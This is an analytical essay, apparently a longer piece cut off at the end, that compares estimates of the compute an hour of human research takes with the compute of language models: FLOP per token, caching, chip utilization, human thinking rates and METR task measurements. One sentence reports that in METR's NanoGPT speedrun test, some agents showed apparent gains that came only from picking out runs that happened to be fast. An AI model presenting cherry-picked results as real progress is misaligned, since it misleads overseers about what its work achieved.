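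Even a reliable version of this method would estimate total parameters rather than the number used for each token, because a model can store facts in experts that it doesn't use for most tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what fraction of its parameters GPT-5.5 uses for each token. If it is one in 30, similar to the open-weight models, a total of 1.5 trillion means 50 billion active parameters and a total of 9.7 trillion means about 320 billion.

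### What a long context adds

To process a token, a model also needs information about the tokens before it, called the context. It gets this information through attention. Each attention layer keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in the context. The layer compares the new token with each key to score how relevant the earlier token is, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores.

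If each list has D numbers, a score takes about 2D FLOP and adding in the value takes another 2D. With L tokens in the context:

attention FLOP per token = 4 × D × L × number of attention layers

Models divide these lists among several attention "heads" that work in parallel. *Diffuse Thinking* (2025) gives the formula as 4 × L × D/H, where H is the number of heads. This is the amount of computation for one head in one layer.

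This cost comes on top of the 2 FLOP per active parameter and grows in proportion to the context. In Kimi K3, D is roughly 7,168 and 24 of the 93 layers use this full form of attention. The two costs are equal when:

4 × 7,168 × 24 × L = 2.1 × 10^11, so L ≈ 300,000 tokens

That is around 225,000 words, about the length of two or three novels. At K3's maximum context of about a million tokens, attention would take 3.5 times as many operations as the parameters do.

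The true crossover is probably lower. K3 has 96 heads, and 7,168 doesn't divide evenly among them, so their lists must have a different total length. If each head uses 128 numbers, as is common, the crossover falls to about 180,000 tokens. K3 also stores its keys and values in compressed form, and calculating directly with them in that form can take several times as many operations.

If all 93 layers used full attention, the two amounts of computation would be equal at only 78,000 tokens by the simple formula. But 69 of the layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which takes less computation. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a different model with the same method, explains that these layers compress the whole history into a state of fixed size, which they correct a little with each new token. Their computation per token therefore doesn't grow with the context. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数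 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI also replaced some of the full-attention layers with "sparse" ones for K3.1 Pro. A sparse layer uses only the parts of the context that seem most relevant.

DeepSeek has reduced the computation used for attention the most. Its V4 models merge the keys and values of neighboring tokens into single entries, and many of their layers then use only the entries that score highest on a quick check. In V4.1-Flash, several layers also share the same entries. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter. The 2-FLOP rule is nearly right at any context length for a model like this, but it can be several times too low on long tasks for a model with full attention in every layer.

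### Fresh input, cached input and output

Once a model has calculated a token's keys and values, the company running it can store them in a KV cache. If the same text comes up again, the model can load the stored results instead of processing the text again. Uncached input tokens and output tokens each take the full 2 FLOP per active parameter. Cached input tokens take almost no computation, although new tokens must still attend to them.

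The difference is very large for agents, because an agent usually calls the model again after every action, and each call includes the entire history so far. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and takes 100 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results from some program. The first call has 10,000 tokens of input, the second 12,000 and the last 208,000. The log adds up to:

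Input over all calls: 10.9 million tokens

Output over all calls: 50,000 tokens

Only about 210,000 of the logged tokens were new, and the rest were input that repeated earlier text. If the cache always worked, the model did not process the repeated text again, so multiplying the logged total by 2 FLOP per active parameter would overstate the operations about fiftyfold, leaving aside attention.

Because caches take up space, a company may delete one while the agent waits for a slow program to finish. The model then has to process the whole history again as fresh input. DeepSeek designed V4.1-Flash to use half as many active parameters for reading input as for writing output, partly because agents generate so much input of this kind. A forecaster needs separate counts of fresh input, cached input and output, because the same total number of tokens can require very different amounts of computation.

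The number of operations is also a poor guide to cost. Cached input takes few operations, but storing the cache and moving it back onto the chips still costs money. By the 2-FLOP rule, writing a token takes as many operations as reading one, yet AI companies typically charge about five times as much to write one.

### Operations performed and chip time occupied

Writing a token costs more than reading one because writing leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. A model can read thousands of tokens of input at once, so the chip can use each weight it fetches from memory thousands of times. But the model normally writes one token at a time, since each new token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the weights again for each token.

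Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, describes the simplest case, a dense model on one chip with a short context. The chip serves a batch of several requests together and writes one token for each of them per step. A step takes as long as the slower of two jobs:

Fetching weights: bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ memory bandwidth

Arithmetic: 2 × parameters × requests in the batch ÷ peak FLOP/s

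Take a dense model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, on an H100. The chip can fetch about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory and perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. For a single request:

Fetching weights: 7 × 10^10 ÷ (3.35 × 10^12) = 0.021 seconds

Arithmetic: 2 × 7 × 10^10 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 0.00007 seconds

For a single request, the chip spends 300 times as long fetching data from memory as calculating, so its utilization is about a third of 1 percent. Adding requests to the batch adds almost no time until there are about 300, when fetching and calculating take equally long. Erdil used a somewhat fuller version of this analysis to estimate the speeds and prices of two Llama 3 models, and the best commercial services came within about a factor of two of those estimates.

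Each request in the batch also needs its own KV cache. The 70 billion weights fill 70 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 33 megabytes for each of 300 requests. DeepSeek's first model needed about 390 kilobytes of cache per token, so 33 megabytes would hold fewer than 90 tokens. V4.1-Flash needs 890 bytes per token, apart from a small cache of fixed size, so the same space could hold about 37,000 tokens. A model with a smaller cache can serve more requests at once, and so do more work on the same chip, even if it performs as many operations per token.

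*Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) reports a test of this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The test sent 144 requests, each with about 128,000 tokens of input and 32,000 of output, to a system that used one group of four chips to generate output. The system could initially generate output for 25 requests at once, producing 1,195 tokens per second. With two memory-saving techniques, it could handle 96 requests at once and produced 2,116 tokens per second. At 2.6 × 10^10 FLOP per token, excluding attention, the higher speed amounts to 5.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s across the four chips, which is less than 3 percent of the peak of a single H100.

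Mixture-of-experts models make it harder to use chips fully. In Kimi K3, an average expert handles only one token in 56, so a batch has to be 56 times larger for each expert to process as many tokens as a dense layer would. The developer also needs enough memory for all 2.8 trillion parameters, including the inactive ones. The total parameter count therefore affects how many chips the developer needs, even though it is the wrong number to use for estimating operations.

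A company can generate each user's tokens faster by spreading a model over more chips, but this takes more chip time per token because the chips lose time passing results to each other. In Erdil's simplified model, running at the highest possible speed takes about three times as much chip time per token as running at the lowest cost. Speculative decoding, which V4.1-Flash uses, is another way to speed up output. A small network predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The main model wastes some operations on wrong predictions, but it still finishes sooner because its speed was limited by memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic.

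Epoch AI's assumption of 5 to 30 percent utilization rests partly on its estimates for two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. Epoch noted that long contexts could lower utilization, as the stress test suggests. Measurements on badly loaded systems, however, can make utilization look too low. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, found that prominent public estimates of AI's energy use were 4 to 20 times too high because they didn't reflect how efficiently large services run. The same study estimates that long reasoning and agent queries use more than ten times the energy of ordinary ones, partly because the chips can serve fewer of them at once.

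To convert operations into chip time, a forecaster divides by the peak rate and then by the utilization. In the reference case, an hour of work takes 6 × 10^15 operations:

At peak: 6 × 10^15 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 3 seconds, or about 0.0008 H100-hours

At 10 percent utilization: 3 ÷ 0.1 = 30 seconds, or about 0.008 H100-hours

Epoch AI's range gives between 10 and 60 seconds. The number of operations is the same in every case.

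### Number precision

A FLOP count doesn't depend on how many bits each number has, but chips do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. At an H100's peak speed, the reference case takes 3 seconds with 8-bit numbers and would take twice as long with 16-bit ones. Some newer chips are faster still with 4-bit numbers, which the H100 can't process directly.

Shorter numbers also take up less memory. Kimi K3's weights need 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits, according to 问舟. Even the 4-bit version needs 18 H100s to hold it. When memory bandwidth is the limit, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights can nearly double the speed at which the model generates tokens, even if the arithmetic runs no faster. DeepSeek-V4's experts have 4-bit weights, but the chips available at the time multiplied 4-bit by 8-bit numbers no faster than they multiplied two 8-bit numbers, so the saving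 was in memory.

Some published efficiency gains combine savings from using fewer operations with savings from using lower-precision numbers. When DeepSeek compares the computation per token of its successive models, it counts a 16-bit operation as 1, an 8-bit operation as one half and a 4-bit operation as one quarter. Switching every operation from 16 to 8 bits would therefore halve a model's "FLOP" even though the number of operations stayed the same. This weighting makes sense for someone buying chips, but the brain anchor doesn't use it. A comparison with the brain anchor should therefore either count unweighted operations on both sides or convert both to time on the same chip.

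### The same ability at different costs per token

Two equally capable models can use very different amounts of computation per token. One reason is that a developer can use more computation in training to reduce the computation needed to run the model. For any amount of training computation, some combination of model size and amount of training text gives the most capable model. A developer who expects to run the model a great deal can instead train a smaller one on much more text, so that each token takes less computation.

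DeepSeek seems to have done this with V4-Flash, which it trained on 32 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 for each active parameter. Nesov guesses that the best ratio is 60 for a model that uses one eighth of its parameters at a time. V4-Flash uses a much smaller fraction, which raises the best ratio, but probably not by enough to explain a fortyfold difference.

A small model can also make up for its size on some tasks by writing more. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash does about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning problems if it has a larger thinking budget. V4-Pro has almost four times as many active parameters, so V4-Flash can write almost four times as many tokens before it uses more operations than V4-Pro. Even with the larger budget, V4-Flash knows fewer facts and falls behind on the most difficult agent tasks.

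In the token method, the computation per token and the number of tokens needed for an hour of a researcher's work have to come from the same model. Multiplying a small model's computation per token by a large model's token count would give an hourly figure that no existing system can achieve.

Developers have also found ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. DeepSeek reports that the untuned V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, beats the untuned version of its predecessor V3.2, with 37 billion, on most benchmarks. Later in 2026, the untuned V4.1-Flash roughly matched the untuned V4-Pro with a third as many active parameters for writing and a sixth as many for reading.

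Extra training computation doesn't appear to explain this. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on more text, 45 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion, but the model has so many fewer active parameters that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what V4-Pro took. DeepSeek credits the design and better training data. However, DeepSeek ran these tests on its own models, and benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness for research.

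Xiao and colleagues made a broader estimate in 2024 by comparing 29 open-source models. They concluded, as *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* recounts, that the number of parameters needed for a given benchmark score halves about every 3.3 months. If that pace held for a year, the computation per token would fall about twelvefold. Li found that open-weight models of a given size got no better at recalling obscure facts between 2023 and April 2026, one clear exception that held up in every check the two researchers ran. Because experts that are idle for a given token can still store facts, this exception limits savings in memory more than savings in computation.

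Efficiency gains outside the model reduce chip time and energy without changing the number of operations. DeepSeek made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast by having its chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that recent improvements in models, serving software and hardware could together cut energy use by a factor of 8 to 20. Only the model improvements would reduce FLOP per token.

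The best available model does not necessarily use less computation per token over time, because developers have used some of the efficiency gains to build larger models. Moonshot AI's flagship, for example, went from 32 billion active parameters in July 2025 to 104 billion a year later. A forecaster has to choose between tracking the best model, whose computation per token can rise, and tracking a fixed level of ability, which takes less computation per token over time.

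Estimates of the brain anchor may change as neuroscientists learn more, but brains don't become more efficient from one year to the next. So if developers cut the active parameters needed for some research task to a third, and the model still uses 30,000 tokens per hour of work, the gap ratio rises from 600 to 1,800.

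## Counting human thought in tokens

The token method requires both the computation per token and the number of tokens per hour. For a thinking-rate estimate, forecasters take a speed at which people type, speak, read or think in words, and assume that a researcher maintains it for the whole hour.

### The proposed rates

Typing is the slowest candidate. People type about 52 words a minute on average, which at three quarters of a word per token gives:

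52 ÷ 0.75 × 60 ≈ 4,200 tokens per hour

Only a small fraction of people can type 120 words a minute, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *The speed of human thought lags far behind your internet connection*. Researchers have many thoughts they never type, so typing speed is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how fast they think.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses 160 words a minute for speech, the recommended pace for narrating a presentation. The token formula covers reading as well as writing, and reading is faster than speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute for nonfiction.

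Other forecasters have chosen a rate for thinking itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, assumed 100 tokens a minute for a person's internal monologue in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 forecast of AI progress. That is 75 words a minute, about half the pace of speech. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used 10 tokens a second, a deliberately generous figure for everything a person writes, says and thinks. Epoch AI used 380 words a minute, the source of the reference case's 30,000 tokens an hour.

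| Rate | Tokens per hour | FLOP per hour at 10^11 active parameters | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing, 52 words a minute | 4,200 | 8.3 × 10^14 | 4,300 |
| Aschenbrenner, 100 tokens a minute | 6,000 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 3,000 |
| Speaking, 160 words a minute | 12,800 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 1,400 |
| Reading, 238 words a minute | 19,000 | 3.8 × 10^15 | 950 |
| Epoch AI, 380 words a minute | 30,400 | 6.1 × 10^15 | 590 |
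| Davidson, 10 tokens a second | 36,000 | 7.2 × 10^15 | 500 |

Davidson has also described his rate as 10 words a second, which would be 48,000 tokens an hour and give a gap ratio of 375. Even with that rate included, the highest rate is less than twelve times the lowest, a small range compared with the four orders of magnitude between Carlsmith's low and high counts of the brain's signals. The brain-based figure is hundreds of times larger than the token-based one at every one of these rates.

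### Where 380 words a minute comes from

Epoch AI presents 380 words a minute as the speed of human thinking, but neither its article nor the accompanying notes describe a measurement behind the number. The article says Epoch AI wanted a rate for thinking because people think much more than they say or write. That is a good reason to choose a rate above the speed of speech, but it doesn't determine how much higher the rate should be.

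The measured speed of inner speech is lower. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, asked 20 adults to make up sentences, some aloud and some silently, and to time themselves. "Expanded" inner speech means full sentences that a person could say aloud. The silent sentences were only slightly faster than the spoken ones, which fits the idea that silent speakers save the time needed to move the tongue and lips. Self-timing is rough, and the psychologists wanted physical measurements to confirm the result.

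A personal essay, *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?*, converts an experimental rate for expanded inner speech from syllables into words and gets about 260 words a minute, or 20,800 tokens an hour. Epoch AI's rate of 30,000 tokens an hour is about 44% higher, and a researcher would have to keep up inner speech at that speed for the whole hour without pausing to reach it.

Adding up all the language that passes through a researcher's day is a better way to justify a number of this size. The essay's model of a language-heavy worker, such as a software engineer, has 4.7 hours of reading for work at 260 words a minute, and inner speech at the same speed for 40 percent of waking time. Over an eight-hour working day, these assumptions give:

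Reading: 4.7 × 60 × 260 ≈ 73,000 words

Inner speech: 8 × 60 × 0.4 × 260 ≈ 50,000 words

Total: 123,000 words, or about 20,500 tokens per hour

Meetings and messages would add to this, while inner speech would be counted twice when it is just the researcher silently pronouncing the text on the page. So 30,000 tokens is a somewhat high but tolerable figure for all the words a researcher takes in and produces in an hour, but it has no visible support as a speed of thought.

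### How much research thought is verbal

Whichever rate a forecaster picks, a thinking-rate estimate is sound only if research thought is largely verbal, someone can count its words, and a token's worth of human words accomplishes as much as one model token.

People are poor judges of how verbal their own thinking is. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt told *Popular Science* ("Not everyone has an internal monologue") that almost everybody believes they have inner speech all the time, and that there are no definitive data on how common it is. Hurlburt and his colleagues study this by giving participants beepers that sound at random. Participants note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and an interviewer later helps them separate inner speech from images, feelings and other experiences. *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking* (Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey, 2013) also distinguishes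 "unsymbolized thinking", in which a person has a definite thought but is aware of neither words nor pictures.

Across studies of this kind, inner speech appears in about 20 to 23 percent of sampled moments, with large differences between people, according to *How Many Tokens Define a Human Life?* Combining the higher share with the measured speed gives:

260 × 60 × 0.23 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 4,800 tokens per hour

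This is less than a sixth of the reference case, and it raises the gap ratio to about 3,800. Aschenbrenner's 6,000 tokens an hour is close to this average, which includes silence, though it looks oddly low as a speed of talking to oneself. However, the samples come from everyday life, and people may talk to themselves more when debugging a program or planning an experiment.

Evidence from brain damage also suggests that reasoning doesn't have to use language. Xie and Alanwar report that people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can still do arithmetic and algebra and work out what other people are thinking. This shows that some of the reasoning research depends on can continue without language. It doesn't show that someone could do research without language, since research also involves reading papers and arguing with colleagues.

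Healthy people also differ in how much inner speech they report. Scientific American's *Not Everyone Has an Inner Voice Streaming through Their Head* describes an experiment in which Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 47 people who reported a strong inner voice with 46 who reported little or none. Those with little inner speech were worse at remembering lists of words and judging whether words rhymed, but did about as well as the others at switching between tasks and comparing pictures. If the amount of inner speech measured the amount of thinking, the differences should have been much broader.

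Now take a mathematician who spends an hour turning a knotted surface over in her head, looking for a way to deform it into a simpler one. At the end she writes down one line, 20 tokens long. The possible figures for her hour are:

The written line: 20 × 2 × 10^11 = 4 × 10^12 FLOP

The reference case's thinking rate: 30,000 × 2 × 10^11 = 6 × 10^15 FLOP

The brain anchor: 3,600 × 10^15 = 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP

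The lowest figure is plainly wrong as a measure of the work, because a model could write the line in so few tokens only if it already had the result. The middle figure is no better justified, since it counts 30,000 tokens of inner speech in an hour that may have contained almost none. A model doing the same work in text would have to describe the surface and each change to it in words or coordinates. That might take anywhere from a few thousand tokens to several million, depending on how compact the notation is, and her thinking speed in words doesn't help narrow that range.

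### Whether anyone can count the words

Some inner speech is clear enough to record. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes an implant that picks up the words people imagine saying. They could use it to communicate at about 120 to 150 words a minute. However, these participants were trying to communicate, so they had a reason to think in complete phrases.

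People often abbreviate when they think to themselves. In what psychologists call condensed inner speech, a single word can replace a whole sentence. A programmer who thinks "cache?" may mean that the program is slow because it keeps recalculating a result it could have stored. The word is one or two tokens, but the full thought is about twenty when written out. Neither count is the correct one, so a count of inner words depends partly on the rules used for counting. The speed measurements avoid this problem by asking for full sentences, but they therefore leave out condensed inner speech, which might be the most common kind in difficult work.

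### Whether a human word does the work of a model token

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so it usually has to write out intermediate steps when a problem needs more computation. A person can work on a problem silently and put only the result into words. Some of a model's reasoning tokens therefore do work that people do without words. If so, a model should need more tokens to solve a problem than a person needs words. The software tasks for which GPT-5 used 3 to 30 times the thinking-rate figure are consistent with this.

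Words may not be the best medium for a model's reasoning either. Researchers have built models that reason in images, or by passing lists of numbers from step to step without turning them into text. Xie and Alanwar report that, on several tasks, such models outperform those that write out their reasoning. If developers adopt these methods widely, the number of tokens will become a poor measure even of how much reasoning a model has done.

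The exchange rate between human words and model tokens must also depend on the model, and a thinking-rate estimate has no place for that. Suppose someone swaps the reference case's model for one with a billion active parameters. The formula then gives:

2 × 10^9 × 30,000 = 6 × 10^13 FLOP per hour

A rate taken from human speech gives 30,000 tokens for an hour of research whichever model does the work, although a small model often has to write more to make up for its size. If a small model uses a hundredth of the computation per token that a larger one does, the hour therefore appears to take a hundredth of the computation, even if the small model can't do any of the research.

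Finding how many model tokens a human token is worth requires a task-matched estimate. Setting this exchange rate by computation would be circular. In the reference case, the brain performs about 600 times as many operations per token as the model, so if value were proportional to computation, one human token would be worth about 600 model tokens. The brain-based and token-based methods would then agree exactly, but only because the 600 comes from dividing one method's answer by the other's.

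### Ten bits per second

Information theory can measure human output in bits instead of words. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Twenty such questions can pick out one item from about a million. A person's information rate depends on how many meaningfully different things they could do in a given time. Meister told The Transmitter that a typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Specifying one of them takes about 10 bits, because 2^10 is 1,024.

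Zheng and Meister, who are biologists at the California Institute of Technology, get the same result from a fast typist's speed of 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made that estimate in 1951, and language models have only recently approached it, according to *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*. Zheng and Meister find similar rates in very different activities. A professional player of the video game StarCraft manages about 10 bits per second, and a champion at memorizing strings of ones and zeros manages about 5.

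A token is about four characters long, so at one bit per character it carries about 4 bits:

10 ÷ 4 × 3,600 = 9,000 tokens per hour

At 10^11 active parameters, this comes to 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP per hour and a gap ratio of 2,000. The conversion is nearly circular for typing, since 120 words a minute is already 9,600 tokens an hour. The StarCraft result is more informative because it suggests that people don't act on information much faster when the task doesn't involve words.

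The estimate also depends on how predictable the text is. If every token were a random choice from a vocabulary of 100,000, it would carry almost 17 bits, and 10 bits per second would be only about 2,200 tokens an hour. Zheng and Meister's table includes a rate of 39 bits per second for speech, from a study of 17 languages. At 4 bits per token, that is about 35,000 tokens an hour. Yet the table gives only 13 bits per second for following English at 160 words a minute. The 39-bit figure is higher mostly because its method treats speech as less predictable, so a forecaster who uses it should also assume correspondingly more bits per token.

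Whatever its true value, the rate measures only how fast a person can select among a task's possible outcomes, according to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026). A typist changes the outcome by pressing a different key, but not by pressing the same key harder. The body, the reflexes and the lower levels of the nervous system can do complicated things that the rate doesn't count. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called one study's findings "airtight" for conscious tasks but noted that including unconscious processes such as walking could reveal much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025).

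The rate is an even poorer guide to computation, because a short answer can take a great deal of computation to find, as when factoring a large number. One of Zheng and Meister's examples is a competitor who studies a scrambled Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds and then solves it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so taking in its state means absorbing 65 bits, or about 12 per second. Working out the solution adds no information in this sense, because the solution follows from the arrangement. Similarly, the answer to whether a mathematical conjecture is true carries at most one bit, however long it took to find.

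Zheng and Meister also estimate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit around 10 bits per second, about the same rate as a whole person's behavior. Information output is therefore a poor measure of computation, since by that measure one neuron could do a researcher's job. They contrast the 10 bits per second of behavioral output with the roughly 10^9 bits per second that enter through the senses. Selecting so few bits from so many may take a great deal of processing, but they consider it unexplained why the parts of the brain that handle the selected bits need so many neurons. A slow output could come from either a wasteful process or a difficult one, so it doesn't settle whether 10^15 FLOP/s is too high for research work.

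### What 18 million tokens an hour would require

One can also work backwards and ask how many tokens an hour of thought would have to contain for the two methods to agree:

3.6 × 10^18 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 1.8 × 10^7 tokens per hour

This break-even rate of 18 million tokens an hour, or 5,000 a second, equals 225,000 words a minute, which is far faster than anyone's inner speech. Inner speech may be condensed, but even if each word of a nonstop monologue at 260 words a minute stood for ten, the total would be 208,000 tokens an hour, and the break-even rate is almost 90 times that.

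A person might instead have hundreds of verbal thoughts at once and be aware of only one. Reaching 18 million tokens would take about 600 simultaneous monologues at Epoch AI's rate. Zheng and Meister doubt that people can pursue even two trains of thought at once, although the senses handle thousands of signals in parallel. Perhaps the brain weighs many possible next thoughts and discards all but one before any becomes conscious. But a language model similarly scores every token in its vocabulary before it writes one, and the formula counts all of that as a single token. A forecaster who counted the brain's discarded candidates would have to count the model's too.

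Vision could supply the number easily. Most AI systems that handle images convert them into tokens before a language model processes them. Suppose that an image takes 1,000 tokens and that a person sees five new images a second:

1,000 × 5 × 3,600 = 18 million tokens per hour

That is only half as many images as people can recognize in a second. But this is a strange way to measure research, because an hour of watching television would score just as highly.

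The mathematician's mental pictures are a better case, since they are part of her work. To reach the break-even rate of 5,000 tokens a second, she would have to revise her picture five times a second, with 1,000 tokens of new and relevant detail each time. Zheng and Meister argue that people's sense of seeing the whole world in rich detail is an illusion. Away from the center of gaze, vision is blurred and poor in color, and people retain very little of what they aren't attending to. Even the world record holder at memorizing a shuffled deck of cards takes in only about 18 bits per second, or less than 5 tokens by the conversion above.

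Her brain may still perform an enormous number of operations to hold the surface steady and rotate it. Those operations produce the picture, much as 2 × 10^11 operations produce a model's token. Counting the brain's operations as thoughts would compare its internal work with only the model's output.

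## Tokens an AI system uses to do an hour of research work

A task-matched estimate doesn't depend on how many words a person thinks. It compares an AI system with skilled people on the same task:

tokens per human hour = tokens the AI system uses ÷ hours the task takes a person

If a person needs two hours to repair a program and an agent repairs it with 3 million tokens, the agent uses 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. This figure is the same whether the agent takes ten minutes or all night.

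The token count is meaningful only if the agent's work is as good as the person's. A repair that a colleague would have to redo doesn't count as two hours of work. The forecaster also has to state how often the agent succeeds, because failed attempts use tokens too. If no system can do a task, there is no token count to put into the formula.

The result also depends on who is timed. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they are new to the project they work on. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. If someone who already knew the program could repair it in 40 minutes, the agent's 3 million tokens would work out to 4.5 million per hour of human work instead of 1.5 million. Most researchers know their own projects well, so figures based on newcomers' times are probably too low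 for them.

### Measurements from 2024 and 2025

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues published RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, in 2024. In an eight-hour run, their agents used about 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens on average:

(29,000,000 + 499,000) ÷ 8 ≈ 3.7 million tokens per hour

Nearly all of this is input, as is usual for agents. With 100 billion active parameters, a model that processed every token afresh would need:

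3.7 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^11 ≈ 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP per hour

Caching would lower this figure. About 85 percent of the tokens agents use through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models, are cached input, according to eWeek's *AI Agents Use 5 Times More LLM Tokens Than Humans*. If the same share applies here and cached tokens take practically no computation, the figure falls to about 1.1 × 10^17.

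The eight hours are the agents' running time, so they equal eight human hours only if a person would have reached the same score in that time. METR later summarized RE-Bench as showing that agents beat people when both have small budgets and fall behind when both have large ones. The number of tokens equivalent to a human hour therefore depends on when in the run one measures it.

The 2025 estimate for GPT-5 is 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour. It is closer to the definition because METR had timed people on the tasks. Epoch AI priced all of these tokens as output, at $10 per million, and put the cost at $1 to $10 per human hour, compared with $50 to $100 for a software engineer.

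With Epoch AI's range of 50 to 300 billion active parameters for GPT-5, instead of the reference case's 100 billion, the computation is:

Low end: 10^5 tokens × 10^11 FLOP = 10^16 FLOP per hour

High end: 10^6 tokens × 6 × 10^11 FLOP = 6 × 10^17 FLOP per hour

The high end is 60 times the low end, even for one model on one set of tasks. It is also unclear how many of the tokens were cached, because METR's public data give only one total for each run, without separating input from output. If 85 percent were cached input, excluding them would reduce both ends to about a seventh.

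### Measurements from 2026

For ordinary office work, the most useful figures come from spending on tokens. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, published examples of Claude Opus 4.7 building financial models, charts and dashboards. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* reports a reader's rough estimate that eight hours of such work costs $7 to $30 in tokens. At an average of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens per workday, or 0.9 to 3.8 million per hour.

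This is weak evidence because it rests on one person's reading of a handful of examples, and the work is not research. The SemiAnalysis examples were still better than what the energy forecast had before, and they lowered its assumption from 140 million tokens per workday to around 10 million.

A better test for research is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR (2026) compared what people and agents achieve on the speedrun for the same money.

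To estimate how much work an improvement takes people, METR interviewed two of the most active contestants about six of their records. They recalled spending about 140 hours for a combined speedup of 9.8 percent, or about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contestants' own. METR settled on roughly 16 hours per 1 percent speedup. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

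Then METR ran six agents starting from the March 2026 record, each with 32 GPUs and up to about $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran their solutions, because they had only picked out runs that happened to be fast. The two newest models found real speedups, about 1 percent for GPT-5.5 and about 1.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

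METR defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the amount of money at which the agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The horizon was about $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8.

METR doesn't state the result in tokens per human hour, but its figures allow an estimate. At the expenditure horizon, an hour's worth of human progress costs the same from either source, so the agent spends about $150 on it. Running experiments took 70 to 90 percent of most agents' spending, which leaves:

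$150 × (10 to 30 percent) = $15 to $45 of tokens per human hour

At the analysts' price of $1 per million tokens, $15 to $45 buys 15 to 45 million tokens, about ten times as many as for the analysts' work.

The table puts these measurements on a common footing, with 100 billion active parameters in each case:

| Measurement | Tokens per human hour | FLOP per human hour, all input fresh | FLOP per human hour, 85 percent of tokens cached |
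|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | 3.7 million | 7.4 × 10^17 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| GPT-5 on METR's tasks, 2025 | 0.1 to 1 million | 2 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^15 to 3 × 10^16 |
| Analysts' work, 2026 | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 1.8 to 7.5 × 10^17 | 0.3 to 1.1 × 10^17 |
| NanoGPT at the expenditure horizon, 2026 | 15 to 45 million | 3 to 9 × 10^18 | 0.5 to 1.4 × 10^18 |

The cached column is more realistic for the analysts and NanoGPT. Their token counts come from a price of $1 per million tokens, and a leading model is that cheap only if most of its input is cached. But both rows involve Claude Opus models, which may be larger than the table assumes. With 450 billion active parameters, which is Vladimir Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models, the figures in both rows would be 4.5 times higher.

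Almost every entry is above the thinking-rate estimate of 6 × 10^15 FLOP per hour, and the NanoGPT figures are within a factor of ten of the brain method's 3.6 × 10^18. For well-defined tasks that a model can handle comfortably, roughly 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP per hour seems a fair estimate. Making a program slightly faster when experts have already worked on it for two years takes perhaps ten times as much.

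The table excludes the computation used to run experiments. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the remaining $105 to $135 per human hour pays for 35 to 45 hours of chip time, or around 3 × 10^20 operations at peak speed. That is about 80 times the brain-based estimate for an hour of the researcher's thinking. METR believes its agents ran experiments wastefully because they had constant access to the GPUs. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power. Neither formula counts experiments as part of the researcher's hour, since a person's experiments need chips too. But if an agent runs extra experiments to make up for weak ideas, it is substituting computation for thought, and a token count doesn't include that computation.

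### What a model token is worth

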